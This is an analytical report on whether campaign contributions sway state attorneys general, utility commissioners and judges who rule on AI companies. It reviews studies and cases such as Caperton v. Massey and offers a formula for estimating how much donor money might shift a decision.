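The political scientists Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch found that companies do not systematically gain when a candidate they funded wins, according to a summary published by the Cato Institute. Their study is larger than Wiedemann's, but it covers politicians who mostly vote on laws and have much less power over a particular company than an attorney general has. It is therefore a reason to start with a low expectation of donor influence, but it does not directly contradict Wiedemann.

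The study also counts gifts to candidates but not independent spending or gifts to DAGA and RAGA, the routes that AI companies mostly use. It excludes companies that back both sides, as several large technology companies did when they gave equal sums to the two associations. The 6 to 7 points therefore don't directly apply to those donors.

### What reporters found in the emails

Reporters can uncover cases that are missing from databases. Lipton (2014), a New York Times reporter, obtained more than 6,000 emails from the offices of attorneys general in over two dozen states. He described lobbyists and lawyers who gave money, paid for conferences at expensive resorts and then asked attorneys general to drop or soften investigations.

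The clearest case concerned 5-Hour Energy, a caffeinated drink. In January 2013, attorneys general in 33 states were investigating whether its advertising was deceptive. The next month, the Democratic Attorneys General Association (DAGA) held a fundraiser at a hotel in Santa Monica, where the company's lawyer, Lori Kalani, approached Missouri's attorney general, Chris Koster. Her firm, Dickstein Shapiro, had given thousands of dollars to Koster's campaigns. Koster said he had not known about the investigation and immediately phoned his office. By the end of the weekend, he had told his staff to withdraw from the investigation.

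Both Koster and Kalani confirmed this account. It therefore shows that access changed a decision, which the statistical studies cannot show, but not that money changed it. Koster said that he withdrew because the investigation had no merit, and that he was angry that his staff had joined it without telling him. A lawyer who had donated nothing might also have persuaded him, but might not have had the chance to speak to him. It is difficult to separate paying for access from paying for a decision when most people never get access.

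A month after the event, Koster began requiring staff to get approval from his top aides before investigating any publicly traded company or any company with more than ten employees. A senior executive of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, had suggested the rule. It probably mattered more than the single case, because it applied to nearly every company worth investigating.

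Companies also felt pressure to give. People connected with 5-Hour Energy gave more than $280,000 to the political funds of attorneys general over two years. One request came by phone from Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, whose staff was involved in the investigation. The company compared such requests to a "ransom" demand. Three states, including Washington, still sued it in July 2014. Donations to one official therefore did not protect the company from others, or even from an official who had asked it for money.

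Lipton also reported on a settlement with Pfizer over its marketing of two medicines. Missouri negotiated separately from the other states and accepted $750,000, at least $350,000 less than it would have received by joining them. Pfizer had given Koster at least $20,000 directly since 2009, more than it gave any other attorney general, and another $320,000 to DAGA. Koster said that a staff lawyer had missed the deadline to join, which left the state with less leverage. But Oregon, which has fewer people, also negotiated on its own and got $3.4 million. That makes Koster's explanation less convincing, although the two states may have had different evidence or laws.

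In Florida, the law firm Dickstein Shapiro lobbied Attorney General Pam Bondi's office for several companies and helped raise money for her. Bondi's office did not act against three of the firm's clients, saying in two cases that it had received few complaints. It also dropped a hotel-tax lawsuit that Bondi's predecessor had filed against online travel companies, including Travelocity and Priceline. The office said the tax law was unclear, as the firm had argued. Florida counties pursued the same question, and the state's Supreme Court eventually sided with the travel companies, so the argument had merit whether or not the fundraising influenced Bondi's office.

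These are the most striking cases a skilled reporter could find. Nobody knows how many investigations the same attorneys general pursued against donors, or how many cases they dropped against companies that gave nothing. The reporting can establish that officials sometimes changed course after a donor's lawyer asked them to, but not how often this happened.

### The Trump Foundation's gift to Pam Bondi's committee

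A better-known case also involved Bondi. In August 2013, New York's attorney general sued Trump University, a business that sold property courses, for fraud. On 13 September, Bondi's office said it was considering joining the lawsuit. Four days later, And Justice for All, a political group supporting her re-election, reported a $25,000 check from the Donald J. Trump Foundation. About a month later, her office said it would not act.

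*Here's Why Trump's Florida Attorney General Scandal Is a Really Big Deal* (Matthews, 2016) cites an Associated Press report that Bondi personally asked Donald Trump for the contribution around the time her office was considering the case. Trump hosted a fundraiser for her at his Florida resort the following year. As a charity, the foundation was barred from giving to political campaigns, and Trump paid the Internal Revenue Service a $2,500 penalty.

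The illegal gift, the request and the dates are established, but an exchange of money for a decision is not. Bondi and Trump both denied one, and in 2017 a Florida prosecutor found too little evidence to support a bribery charge. Trump University settled the New York case and two private lawsuits for $25 million in November 2016 without admitting wrongdoing. The complaints therefore had some substance, but this does not mean that Florida needed its own lawsuit.

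The Bondi case is stronger evidence than xAI's gift to DAGA, which came after Colorado had already paused its law. Bondi's decision was still open, and she had asked for the money, which went to a group supporting her. But capture can happen without the agreement that prosecutors must prove in a bribery case, so the gift could have changed her decision even if she never promised anything. She might also have declined to join the lawsuit without the gift, since another state was already running it. A useful check would be to compare her decision with those of attorneys general who had similar numbers of complaints and received no gift.

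### Ideology and settlement money

Attorneys general have other reasons to sue or not to sue, most obviously ideology, and these can look like the influence of donors. In 2011 Oklahoma's attorney general, Scott Pruitt, sent federal regulators a letter that lawyers for Devon Energy, an oil and gas company, had written. His staff had changed only a few words. Energy companies gave Republican attorneys general record sums in the following years. But Pruitt had campaigned in 2010 against what he saw as interference from Washington, and Lipton wrote that the officials and the companies shared a philosophy. Much of that money probably went to officials because they already agreed with the companies, though a company that can draft an official's letters has more influence than most people who agree with him.

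In Wiedemann's data, which combine antitrust, consumer and environmental cases, the value of a connection does not seem to depend much on the attorney general's party. There were some signs that connections were worth more where Democrats controlled the legislature, possibly because companies need a friendly attorney general more when laws are stricter. These differences rest on even fewer elections than the main result, which is a reason to check a particular official's record as well as their party.

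Money from settlements can push the other way, towards suing. Many attorneys general hire private law firms for large cases. The firm pays most of the costs and, if the state wins, typically keeps 20 percent of the money. Lipton found that some of these firms gave attorneys general tens of thousands of dollars, often just before or after signing a contract (quoted in Election Law Blog's *The latest from Eric Lipton/NYT on state AGs*). According to Matthews, lawyers who sue companies gave attorneys general close to $10 million over ten years.

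At a 20 percent fee, such a firm would earn $275 million from a settlement the size of Google's $1.375 billion deal with Texas. A firm that could earn that much has as much reason to fund an attorney general as a company that fears a lawsuit does. The Washington Examiner's *Attorneys general urged to revisit contracts with ‘Shady Eight’ Democrat-donating firms* covers a report by the Alliance for Consumers, which objects that these firms give heavily to Democrats. The group has its own politics, but the concern applies to donations to either party.

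Someone judging a state's lawsuit against an AI company should therefore find out whether a private firm is running the case, what share of any recovery it would receive, and whether its lawyers gave to the attorney general. A case can be well founded even if the firm would receive a large share and its lawyers were donors. Contingency fees also let a small office take on a company that could otherwise outspend it.

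### Contributions and utility regulators

Research on utility regulators has a different weakness. Most of it covers money given to legislators and governors, who can influence commissioners, rather than to the commissioners themselves.

De Figueiredo and Edwards (2007), in *Does Private Money Buy Public Policy?*, studied telephone companies. A 1996 federal law made established phone companies rent their lines to new competitors, and state commissions set the price. Prices were supposed to reflect costs, but at the end of 2002 renting a line cost less than $3 a month in central Chicago and more than $12 in Houston, a gap that differences in cost could hardly explain. The new companies wanted low prices and the established ones wanted high prices, so both had a reason to make campaign contributions.

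In the 2005 draft of the paper, de Figueiredo and Edwards analyzed more than 53,000 contributions, worth over $22 million, to candidates for state legislatures. Comparing states with one another, they found no link between the competitors' share of the money and the price. But when they followed the same states over three election cycles, a rise of ten percentage points in the competitors' share was associated with a price about 4 percent lower. Money from the current cycle mattered, but money from the cycle before had no clear effect. They took this as a sign of quick exchanges rather than long relationships.

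Following the same states over time accounts for permanent differences between them, such as geography, but not for a competitor that gives more in a state because it already expects the price to fall there and plans to enter the market. To rule this out, de Figueiredo and Edwards used a ranking of states in place of the contribution figures, but they built the ranking from those same figures, so it would carry over most of the problem. They also calculated that unmeasured factors would have to be more than five times as important as the measured ones to explain the result away. That is more reassuring, though it assumes that the measured factors are a fair guide to the unmeasured ones.

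Van Orden's *Power Play* studies the repeal of a federal act that had barred many electricity companies from giving company funds to politicians since 1935. Congress repealed the act in 2005 for reasons related to mergers, and utilities had not sought the repeal mainly for its effect on campaign money. The repeal made these gifts legal in 30 states, while state laws still banned them in the other 20. Before the repeal, commissions in the two groups of states had allowed utilities similar profits. Afterwards, commissions in the 30 states allowed a return on shareholders' investment that was 0.4 percentage points higher, worth about $4 million a year to a typical utility. The companies had increased their giving by only about $46,000 a year.

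That is a return of nearly $90 for each dollar, which is suspicious because utilities would presumably give far more if the return were that high. Van Orden's comparison group adds to the doubt. Contributions in the 30 states also rose among utilities that had never been under the federal ban, whose giving the repeal should not have affected. The political climate there may have been changing for other reasons. However, the exempt utilities did not win higher profits, which supports Van Orden's interpretation.

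The increase in profits was concentrated in states where the legislature helps choose commissioners. Van Orden had too little data to test states with elected commissioners separately. Direct gifts from these utilities to commissioners appeared in only two states, Louisiana and Oklahoma, and totaled $102,274 over 16 years. The study is therefore good evidence that politicians can pass on a donor's wishes to regulators, but weak evidence about donors to elected commissioners.

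Insurance regulation is a useful comparison because some states elect their insurance commissioners. *Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?* (Fouirnaies and Fowler, 2021) examined states that changed their rules on company contributions and found little sign that insurers benefited from being able to give. Some of its results suggested a benefit where voters elect the insurance commissioner. Those commissioners are the most similar to elected utility commissioners, but a benefit that appears in only some of many tests can easily be chance. *Political Donations and Rent-Seeking* (Wen) found that health insurers that gave more to state officials received higher public insurance premiums in states that already had more corruption. An average across all states could therefore miss an effect in some of them.

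### Arizona's largest utility and its regulators

The elected Arizona Corporation Commission sets electricity rates, and Arizona Public Service is the most important company it regulates. In 2014 outside groups that did not name their donors spent heavily to help two Republicans win seats on the commission. For years the company would not say whether it had paid for this. In 2019, under pressure from commissioners, its parent company, Pinnacle West, acknowledged giving more than $10 million to political groups active in the 2014 elections. Pinnacle West had also spent about $4 million, openly, on the 2016 commission race.

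In 2017 the commission allowed the company to raise its rates by about $95 million a year. Nobody can say how much of that increase resulted from the spending without knowing what a commission with no such backing would have approved. The increase was part of a settlement that many of the parties had signed, and commissions often grant utilities some of what they ask for.

Commissioner Bob Burns's record is evidence against the simple view that campaign money buys loyalty. The company's money supported him and other Republicans in 2016, even though he had been trying to force the company to disclose its earlier spending. He voted against the rate rise. The company probably preferred him to his opponents without expecting his loyalty.

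The five-year delay mattered more for voters, who could not hold a candidate responsible for accepting a utility's help in 2014 without knowing about it. By the time they found out, the commission had already decided the rate case.

### Georgia's commission elections of 2025 and 2026

Voters in Georgia had more information to judge by. The state's five-member Public Service Commission regulates Georgia Power, the main electricity company. Under a Republican majority, it approved six rate increases in three years that together added $43 a month to the average household's bill. In November 2025 two Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, defeated Republican commissioners. *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026) reports that observers described the vote as a referendum on power bills.

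A year later, control of the commission was at stake, and outside groups spent more than $5 million. Groups favourable to industry put over $3 million behind one Republican, Josh Tolbert, and climate groups raised more than $2 million for the Democratic candidates. Tolbert lost to Shelia Edwards, and Hubbard beat Fitz Johnson, the Republican he had defeated in 2025. Democrats will hold three of the five seats from January 2027. This will be their first majority in 30 years, according to Jones (2026) in *Democrats flip control of Georgia utility commission for first time in decades*.

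Donors with more money can lose when voters care about the subject, as they did in Georgia. People see their power bill every month, and many connected it with the data centres arriving in the state. Georgia Power had frozen its basic rates and lowered bills over the summer, but that did not save the Republican majority.

The 2026 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Democrats did well almost everywhere that year and swept Georgia's statewide offices. Many people who voted for Edwards may have been voting against the national Republican party. The 2025 result is more persuasive, since voters removed two sitting commissioners in a year with no federal elections to draw attention away. Even so, we can't know from either election what would have happened without the industry's money, which may have reduced Tolbert's margin of defeat.

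Voters are also a limited check because they cannot judge decisions whose details are hidden from them. Fortune's *Democrats just won control of Georgia Power’s regulator for the first time* (2026) reports that the utility's contract to supply an OpenAI data centre was entirely redacted. Voters could decide that bills were too high but could not find out whether this contract was a good deal for households. They also judge a commissioner's whole record, and only after the decisions have been made. A new majority cannot easily undo contracts and power plants that the old one approved.

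The winners have supporters too, including climate groups that wanted the commission to challenge Georgia Power's plans for gas-fired power plants. Canary Media's *New Dem regulators plan to take on Georgia Power’s data center gas* describes a majority that intends to do so. This looks mostly like selection, because the candidates campaigned on it. But Edwards and Hubbard will vote on individual projects as members of what Swartz calls a "quasi-judicial" body, and developers are entitled to the same fair hearing from them as households were from the old majority. Voting against a gas plant just to keep the climate groups' support would also be capture.

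Voters rarely have anything as clear as a power bill to guide them when they elect judges and attorneys general. Most people would not notice the effects of a decision not to investigate a chatbot company, and the company's donations may be hidden behind an association or a nonprofit. Voters are therefore probably least able to hold an attorney general accountable for the cases the office never opens, where the evidence about donors is also thinnest.

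## Estimating how far money could change a decision

No study has measured whether campaign money changes decisions about AI. The estimates below use researchers' findings from other disputes to illustrate what might happen with an AI company's money. They are untested and shouldn't be quoted as its actual effect, but they are useful for comparing disputes. A dispute where money might make a difference of 6 percentage points deserves more attention than one where the difference might be 0.2.

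### The formula

The aim is to estimate how much more likely the donor's preferred outcome becomes because an official wants to keep the donor for the next election. It takes five numbers:

- **N** is the chance that the donor would get the outcome without the money.
- **S** is the rise in the share of the official's campaign money that comes from donors who want that outcome, in percentage points.
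- **E** is the measured effect, meaning how much the chance of a favourable vote rises with each extra point of share.
- **B** is the part of E that is bias and not selection, from 0 to 1.
- **V** is how much a change in one official's vote changes the final outcome. It is 1 for an official who decides alone.

Chance of the outcome with the money = N + (S × E × B × V)

The part in brackets is the estimate of how far the money could change the decision.

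A reasonable way to find N is to look at how the official decided similar cases before the donor gave anything, or how similar officials without such donors decided them. Money has less effect when N is close to 0 or 100 percent. In Kang and Shepherd's statistical model of state supreme court justices, ten extra points of business money add nearly 6 points to the chance of a pro-business vote from a justice who was evenly split, but only about 2 points if the justice already had a 10 or 90 percent chance of voting that way. The estimated effect of money should therefore be about a third as large when the law strongly favours one side as when the official is evenly split.

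The formula depends on these assumptions:

1. AI companies' money affects officials as much as other business money has.
2. The share from one donor, or a few donors with the same aim, works like the share from business as a whole, which is what Kang and Shepherd measured.
3. Every extra point of share has the same effect. Shepherd's 2013 results suggest that the first few points matter most, so the formula may understate a first gift and overstate a later one.
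4. The official knows who gave and what they want.
5. Bias makes up the same part of the link in an AI dispute as in the cases that researchers studied.
6. Members of a court vote independently of one another.
7. Worry about the next election is the only form of capture. Gratitude for past help and hopes of a later job are left out.
8. The money did not change who won the election.

The last assumption may not hold in a close race, so that case needs a separate calculation. Suppose a donor's money raises a candidate's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and this candidate is 40 points more likely than the opponent to rule for the donor. The money then raises the donor's chance of a favourable ruling by 2 points (5 percent of 40), even if it does not influence how either candidate would rule.

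### A judge on a seven-member court

Suppose a chatbot company loses a consumer protection case and appeals to a state supreme court with seven justices. One justice got 30.7 percent of their campaign money from business donors, which is the average in Kang and Shepherd's follow-up study, and that share then rises by ten percentage points.

In that study, a rise of this size was associated with a 5.39-point increase in the chance of a vote for the business before the justices' final term and a 4.62-point increase during it. Bias accounts for the difference, about 0.8 points. If the drop of half to two-thirds reported in the scholars' book is right, bias accounts for 2.7 to 3.6 points, but the truth is probably nearer the lower estimate. An estimate that left out B would be 5.4 points, seven times the follow-up's figure for bias.

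Raising the business share of a campaign's money by ten percentage points is not very expensive. The average campaign in the follow-up study raised $478,887, so a business donor would have to add about $81,000 to lift the business share from 30.7 to 40.7 percent. In the most expensive campaign, which raised $1.8 million, the same increase would take about $303,000. Contribution limits would often force several donors to share the cost.

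One justice's vote decides the case only if the other six split three to three. If each of the six is equally likely to vote either way, their votes can combine in 64 (2⁶) equally likely ways. Twenty of these are three-to-three splits, so the justice's vote decides the case about 31 percent of the time (20/64), and V is 0.31.

If the same donors gain ten points with all seven justices, each justice shifts the court's decision by 0.31 times the change in their own vote, and the seven together shift it by about 2.2 times that change (7 × 0.3125). The total is more than 1 because majority voting amplifies a small tilt that all the justices share. Adding the seven effects is accurate only for small changes, but for a change of 3.6 points it overstates the result by less than a tenth of a point.

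| Source of the bias figure | Change in one justice's vote | Change in the outcome if one justice is affected | Change in the outcome if all seven are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up study | 0.8 points | 0.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Book, lower figure (half) | 2.7 points | 0.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Book, upper figure (two-thirds) | 3.6 points | 1.1 points | 7.8 points |

Justices read the same briefs and often agree, so their votes are not independent coin tosses. If the case is strong enough that each of the other six has an 80 percent chance of voting for the company, the chance of a three-three split falls from 31 percent to 8 percent. A justice who sides with each party equally often across many cases could still rarely cast the deciding vote. But on a court with three reliable votes on each side, the seventh justice decides every close case, V is close to 1, and a donor has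 reason to concentrate on that justice.

A trial judge decides alone, so V is 1 and the estimate is 0.8 to 3.6 points for a ten-point rise. But the figures for E and B come only from supreme courts, and research on Houston's trial judges suggests that money can matter more where nobody reviews a decision.

These effects are small in a single case but add up over a term. If a justice hears forty business cases a year for six years, a bias of 0.8 percentage points would change about two of the 240 votes. The book's figures imply six to nine changed votes.

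### An attorney general who may investigate

An attorney general decides alone, so V is 1 and the calculation is simpler. But Wiedemann did not measure how the effect changes with a donor's share of the money, so S and E become a single figure, the fall in a company's chance of being investigated if it backed the winner.

Wiedemann's preferred estimate is a fall of 6 to 7 points, so 6 is a reasonable starting figure. If a $250,000 gift, the size of Anthropic's to the Republican attorneys general association, lowers the chance of an investigation by 6 points, it pays for itself only if the investigation would cost the company more than about $4.2 million ($250,000 ÷ 0.06), including lawyers, penalties and any changes to the product.

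The penalties in California's SB 53 are much smaller, at no more than $1 million per violation. Under section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code, a company commits a violation if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own safety framework. A 6-point fall in the chance of one maximum penalty is worth $60,000, less than a quarter of the gift. The company would need to expect five such penalties for the reduced risk to justify the gift. It might expect that many, because the section has no rule for counting violations, and a prosecutor could argue that one badly handled incident broke several duties.

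The 6 points could easily be too high. Wiedemann's unadjusted estimate was a fall of about 3 points, which is also what would remain if half of the 6 were selection. At 3 points, the gift needs $8.3 million at stake to pay for itself. At 1.5 points, the lower end of the plausible range around Wiedemann's preferred estimate, it needs nearly $17 million. Wiedemann's randomization test gave no clear sign of any effect, and if the true effect is zero, the gift would not pay for itself at any stake.

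It is also doubtful that Wiedemann's figures apply to a $250,000 gift, because the average gift in his data was about $3,000 and the largest in a close race was $50,000. Investigations fell by about 4 points for companies that gave more than the median amount and by about 9 points for those that gave less, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore no evidence that a gift eighty times the average would have a larger effect than an average one.

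If $3,000 bought a 6-point fall, it would pay for itself with only $50,000 at stake, and almost every large company should give to every likely winner, but most don't. The economist Gordon Tullock raised a version of this puzzle in 1972, asking why there is so little political money if it earns such high returns. The returns are probably lower than estimated, though companies may instead be missing a profitable investment. Lower returns would be a reason to prefer 3 points to 6.

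AI companies also probably face a much higher starting risk than the 8 to 9 percent that companies on the losing side faced in Wiedemann's sample. According to *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* (Weaver, Cease and Kromm, 2026), attorneys general from both parties were already working on gaps in federal AI rules in 2025. A fall of 6 percentage points from 8.5 percent removes about 70 percent of the risk. For a company with a 50 percent chance of an investigation, the same proportion would be a fall of 35 points, which is hard to believe for a case that reporters and other states are watching. Assuming a 6-point fall at any starting risk is more cautious, but the data don't show which method is right.

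A friendly attorney general also protects a company in only one state. The fifteen states that wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach asserted that it may have broken state consumer protection and data privacy laws, which attorneys general across the country enforce. If each of fifteen offices independently had an 8.5 percent chance of investigating a company, the chance that at least one would do so is 73.6 percent. A gift that cut one office's chance by 6 percentage points would lower the overall chance to 71.9 percent, a gain of less than 2 points for a company that mainly wants to avoid any investigation.

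For a donor that wants strict enforcement, the calculation should instead estimate how much money raises the chance that a competitor is investigated. No study has measured that effect. Fairness requires trying the same range, 0 to 6 points, while acknowledging that the evidence is even weaker here.

### Approvals, injunctions and precedents

Fines are a small part of what officials can do to an AI company, so comparing a gift only with an SB 53 penalty understates what the gift could be worth. An attorney general can object to a restructuring, and a court can order a company to stop selling a product. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so a decision that changes the value of either by a tenth of a percent is worth about $1 billion. The table shows what a 6- or 3-point fall in the chance of a bad outcome would be worth to a company, and how small a fall would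 repay a $250,000 gift.

| Decision | Amount at stake | Value of 6 points | Value of 3 points | Change that repays the gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One maximum SB 53 penalty | $1 million | $60,000 | $30,000 | 25 points |
| A one-month halt to a product that earns $1.2 billion a year | $100 million | $6 million | $3 million | 0.25 points |
| An approval worth 0.1 percent of a $1 trillion company | $1 billion | $60 million | $30 million | 0.025 points |
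| A settlement as large as Google's with Texas in 2025 | $1.375 billion | $82.5 million | $41 million | 0.018 points |

With $1 billion at stake, the gift pays for itself if it changes the outcome once in 4,000 times, or 0.025 percentage points. No study could detect an effect that small. The standard error of Wiedemann's preferred estimate is 2.6 points, about a hundred times larger. A company can therefore give sensibly without knowing whether its gifts work. This makes the size of a gift weak evidence of the company's influence and better evidence of what the company could lose.

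The 6 points come from investigations, and an approval may be harder to influence. Delaware's review of OpenAI involved outside experts who might have noticed a decision that did not fit the evidence. A company is more likely to benefit on the smaller terms of an approval, such as how many directors must be independent, because reasonable people can disagree about them and it is hard to prove that the official was too generous.

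A precedent can make an appeal worth much more than the judgment itself. Suppose the chatbot company is appealing a $2 million judgment, and the ruling will settle the same legal question in fifty later cases of similar size. The appeal is then worth about $100 million to the company. Raising the business share by ten points for all seven justices would cost about $565,000, at average campaign sizes. On the follow-up study's figures, this would improve the company's chance of winning by 1.7 points, which is worth about $34,000 on the first judgment alone and $1.7 million when the later cases are included. Donors who are not parties to the case, including the company's competitors, may have the same interest in the precedent, so S should include their money.

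The formula leaves out the amount at stake because that amount does not show whether an official will yield. The amount is still useful for judging which donors have a reason to try to influence the official and how much harm would follow if they succeeded. A 1-point risk on an approval worth $1 billion may deserve more attention than a 6-point risk on a fine.

### Whether the old figures fit AI money

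The studies behind E and B mostly cover direct contributions from ordinary businesses, made when few voters cared about the industry. AI money differs in ways that could make the estimates too high or too low.

The figures for judges exclude outside spending, so estimating its effect requires an untested assumption about how much a justice values it compared with direct gifts. Suppose an outside group funded by business spends $500,000 in support of the average justice in the follow-up study. If the justice values that spending as much as direct gifts, the business share rises by 35 points and the bias in that justice's vote is 2.7 points. If the justice values it half as much, the share rises by 24 points and the bias is 1.8 points. If the justice ignores it, the bias is zero.

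A candidate can't control an outside group's advertisements and may dislike them. But a group can spend far more than any direct donor, and it can spend against an official as well as for one. The threat of opposition spending may influence an official without appearing in any filing. Moore reported that Leading the Future has tried to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in a federal race. An official elsewhere who noticed this might become more cautious with AI companies even though S in the formula is zero.

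A $250,000 gift to the Republican organisations for attorney general races was less than 1 percent of the $29 million they took in during 2025. If we spread the gift evenly over everything they paid for, it accounts for at most about $43,000 of the $5 million that the Republican association's fund gave Brenna Bird in Iowa, or about 0.6 percent of what she raised. If attorneys general responded to money as supreme court justices do, the bias would be between 0.05 and 0.2 points.

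This may understate the effect, because $43,000 is still about fourteen times the average direct gift in Wiedemann's study. The association's events also let donors meet attorneys general, and the 5-Hour Energy case showed how much one conversation can influence an official. If there is evidence of a private meeting about a case, what happened afterwards is a more reliable guide than shares.

Bond and McDaniel (2026), in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, linked the heavy spending in the midterm elections to political divisions within the AI industry. By late October, groups that favour the industry had spent over $29 million on candidates for Congress, and groups sceptical of AI had spent $21 million, according to Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*. These totals exclude spending by nonprofits that do not name their donors.

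If money from opposing sides has equal and opposite effects, only the difference counts. Suppose 29 percent of a judge's campaign money came from donors who want light regulation and 21 percent from donors who want strict regulation. In a dispute about a safety law, S is 8 points and the bias, using the follow-up's figures, is 0.6 points. It would be 2.2 points if the second group had not donated. The reanalysis of Shepherd's data supports this approach, since it found that money from opponents of business raised the chance of votes against business.

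But two AI companies with opposite views on safety laws may both want cheap electricity for data centres. In a dispute about power prices, their shares would add up to 50 points, and the estimate would be 3.9 points. Donations from the same companies can therefore offset each other with one official and add up with another, so S has to cover only the donors who want a particular outcome, not the whole AI industry.

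Kang and Shepherd left out cases with a business on each side, so their figures do not apply when one AI company sues another. The figures are also a poor fit when an attorney general sues an AI company whose competitor has funded the attorney general's campaign.

**Public opposition.** Campaign money helps officials win votes, but helping an unpopular industry loses them votes. Seven in ten Americans oppose building data centres in their area, according to a Gallup poll that Rouhandeh cites. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, received $4.5 million from groups that favour the industry, more than three times as much as any other candidate. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and an advertisement said that data centres were paying for her campaign. In a poll published on 28 October the race was tied, although South Carolina is strongly Republican.

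The Republican senator Jon Husted welcomed data centres as Ohio's lieutenant governor, but later sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres require. He may have changed his mind for other reasons, but AI-sceptic groups had spent more against him than against anyone else. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that AI super PACs were also changing tactics because of opposition from voters in both parties.

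An official who is thinking about re-election has to weigh the votes that campaign money could win against the votes that a decision could lose. Ruth Alder, the hypothetical utility commissioner whom a developer backed with $2 million, might expect the next $2 million to win her 3 points of the vote. If she would lose 4 points by making every household pay for the power line, the money gives her no reason to favour the developer. She might even rule against the developer when the case against it is weak, which would be unfair. But if the decision is about a technical term in a contract that the public can't read, she may lose almost no votes by favouring the developer, and would keep almost all of the 3-point gain.

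Public opposition should therefore greatly lower the estimate of money's influence on a rezoning vote or a well-publicised rate case, but hardly lower it for an investigation that an attorney general quietly drops or a dispute over which documents a company must hand over. Polls about data centres are also weak evidence of public opinion on disputes over training data or safety reports, which most voters do not follow.

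### Low, middle and high cases

The formula estimates the risk before a decision. Once the official has decided in the donor's favour, the chance that money was responsible is the amount money added to the chance of that outcome, divided by the total chance of that outcome. If a company had a 50 percent chance of winning without the money, and money added 0.8 points, about 1.6 percent of such wins would be due to money. If money added 7.8 points, about 13 percent would be. For attorneys general, a 6-point effect would mean that about 6 percent of the connected companies that escape investigation do so because of the connection. Even at 13 percent, most decisions that favour a donor would have been the same without the money.

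The inputs are uncertain, so a reader can usually place a dispute in one of three ranges but no more precisely than that. Anthropic's gift to the Republican association belongs in the low range for any one attorney general's decision, unless evidence of direct contact appears. Kathy Jennings's future decisions about OpenAI are harder to place. The Statehouse Fund's heavy spending on her race points to the middle range or above, but her large winning margin and the public attention on OpenAI point lower.

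| Case | Change in the chance of the outcome | Typical facts | What would move the dispute to another case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than 1 point | The money reached one justice out of seven, or went to an association that supports many candidates. | Up: the same donors funded most of the court, or the official met the donor privately about the case. |
| Middle | 1 to 5 points | One official decides, and donors who want the same outcome supplied ten or more extra points of the money. | Up: one donor supplied a third of the money and few people will see the decision. Down: rival donors gave similar amounts, or the official cannot run for any office again. |
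| High | 5 points or more | One official relies heavily on one donor, or the same donors back a whole court, and the book's larger figures for bias are right. | Down: the law clearly favours one side, or a ruling for the donor would be public and unpopular. |

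## Testing whether an official should step aside

Someone who thinks a donor may influence a decision can ask the official to step aside, or ask a court to remove the official from the case. The chance of success depends mostly on the official's job. The Constitution sets a minimum standard for judges, and most states add their own rules. Attorneys general and utility commissioners face much looser limits on deciding matters that affect their donors.

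### The constitutional test for judges

The U.S. Supreme Court has required a judge to step aside because of campaign support only once, in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). In August 2002 a West Virginia jury found that Massey had committed fraud and interfered with other companies' contracts, and awarded $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his mining companies. Before Massey appealed to the state's highest court, its chief executive, Don Blankenship, set out to unseat one of the five justices in the 2004 election.

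Blankenship gave the legal maximum of $1,000 to the campaign of the challenger, the lawyer Brent Benjamin. He also gave almost $2.5 million to an outside group that supported Benjamin, and spent just over $500,000 on his own mailings and advertisements. The total of about $3 million was three times what Benjamin's committee spent, and more than all his other supporters spent combined. Benjamin won by 53.3 percent to 46.7.

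Caperton asked Benjamin three times to step aside, and he refused each time. In November 2007 the court threw out the verdict by three votes to two, with Benjamin in the majority. Photographs then appeared showing another justice from the majority on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera. That justice withdrew from the rehearing, and so did a dissenter who had publicly criticised Blankenship. Benjamin, by then acting chief justice, chose both replacements, and Massey won again by three votes to two.

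The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in June 2009. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the majority opinion, did not ask whether Benjamin was actually biased, because outsiders cannot check a judge's own account of his motives. Kennedy asked whether the average judge in Benjamin's position would probably be neutral. He found a "serious risk of actual bias" when someone with a personal stake in a case had a significant and disproportionate influence in putting the judge on it. Three things mattered most:

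- **Relative size.** Kennedy compared Blankenship's money with everything given to the campaign and everything spent in the election.
- **Effect on the election.** The money had to appear to have influenced the result, but Caperton did not have to prove that Benjamin would have lost without it.
- **Timing.** The case was already pending or imminent when Blankenship spent the money, so he could foresee that the winner would hear the appeal.

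Caperton didn't need evidence of a bargain either. His lawyers argued that Justice Benjamin would feel a debt of gratitude, and Justice Kennedy agreed that this was enough of a temptation. The test therefore depends on the last campaign, but Kang and Shepherd's research on judges in their final term suggests that the next campaign matters too. A judge who can never run again may have to step aside because of an old donor, but the test doesn't require this of a judge who hopes for a company's first gift next year.

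According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal group that filed a brief in the case, the West Virginia court issued a new decision without Benjamin in November 2009, and Massey won again. The court would probably have overturned the verdict against Massey even if Benjamin had stepped aside at the start, which fits the estimate that most decisions in a donor's favour would have been the same without the money.

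### The dissent and what courts did next

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main dissent and listed forty questions that he thought the majority had left open. Several would come up in almost any dispute involving AI money:

- Does money given to an independent group count in the same way as money given to the candidate?
- How long does the risk of bias last after an election?
- If a trade association pays, must the judge avoid cases that involve any of its members?
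- What if the donor is not a party but has a strong interest in the ruling?
- Does a judge who wins feel hostile towards people who spent money on the other side?

Roberts also noted that Benjamin controlled none of Blankenship's money except the $1,000. An outsider's clumsy advertisements can hurt the candidate they are meant to help. He warned that a rule for extreme cases does not stay confined to them. In 1989 the Court created a rule about civil penalties for "the rare case", and eight years later it abandoned the rule as unworkable.

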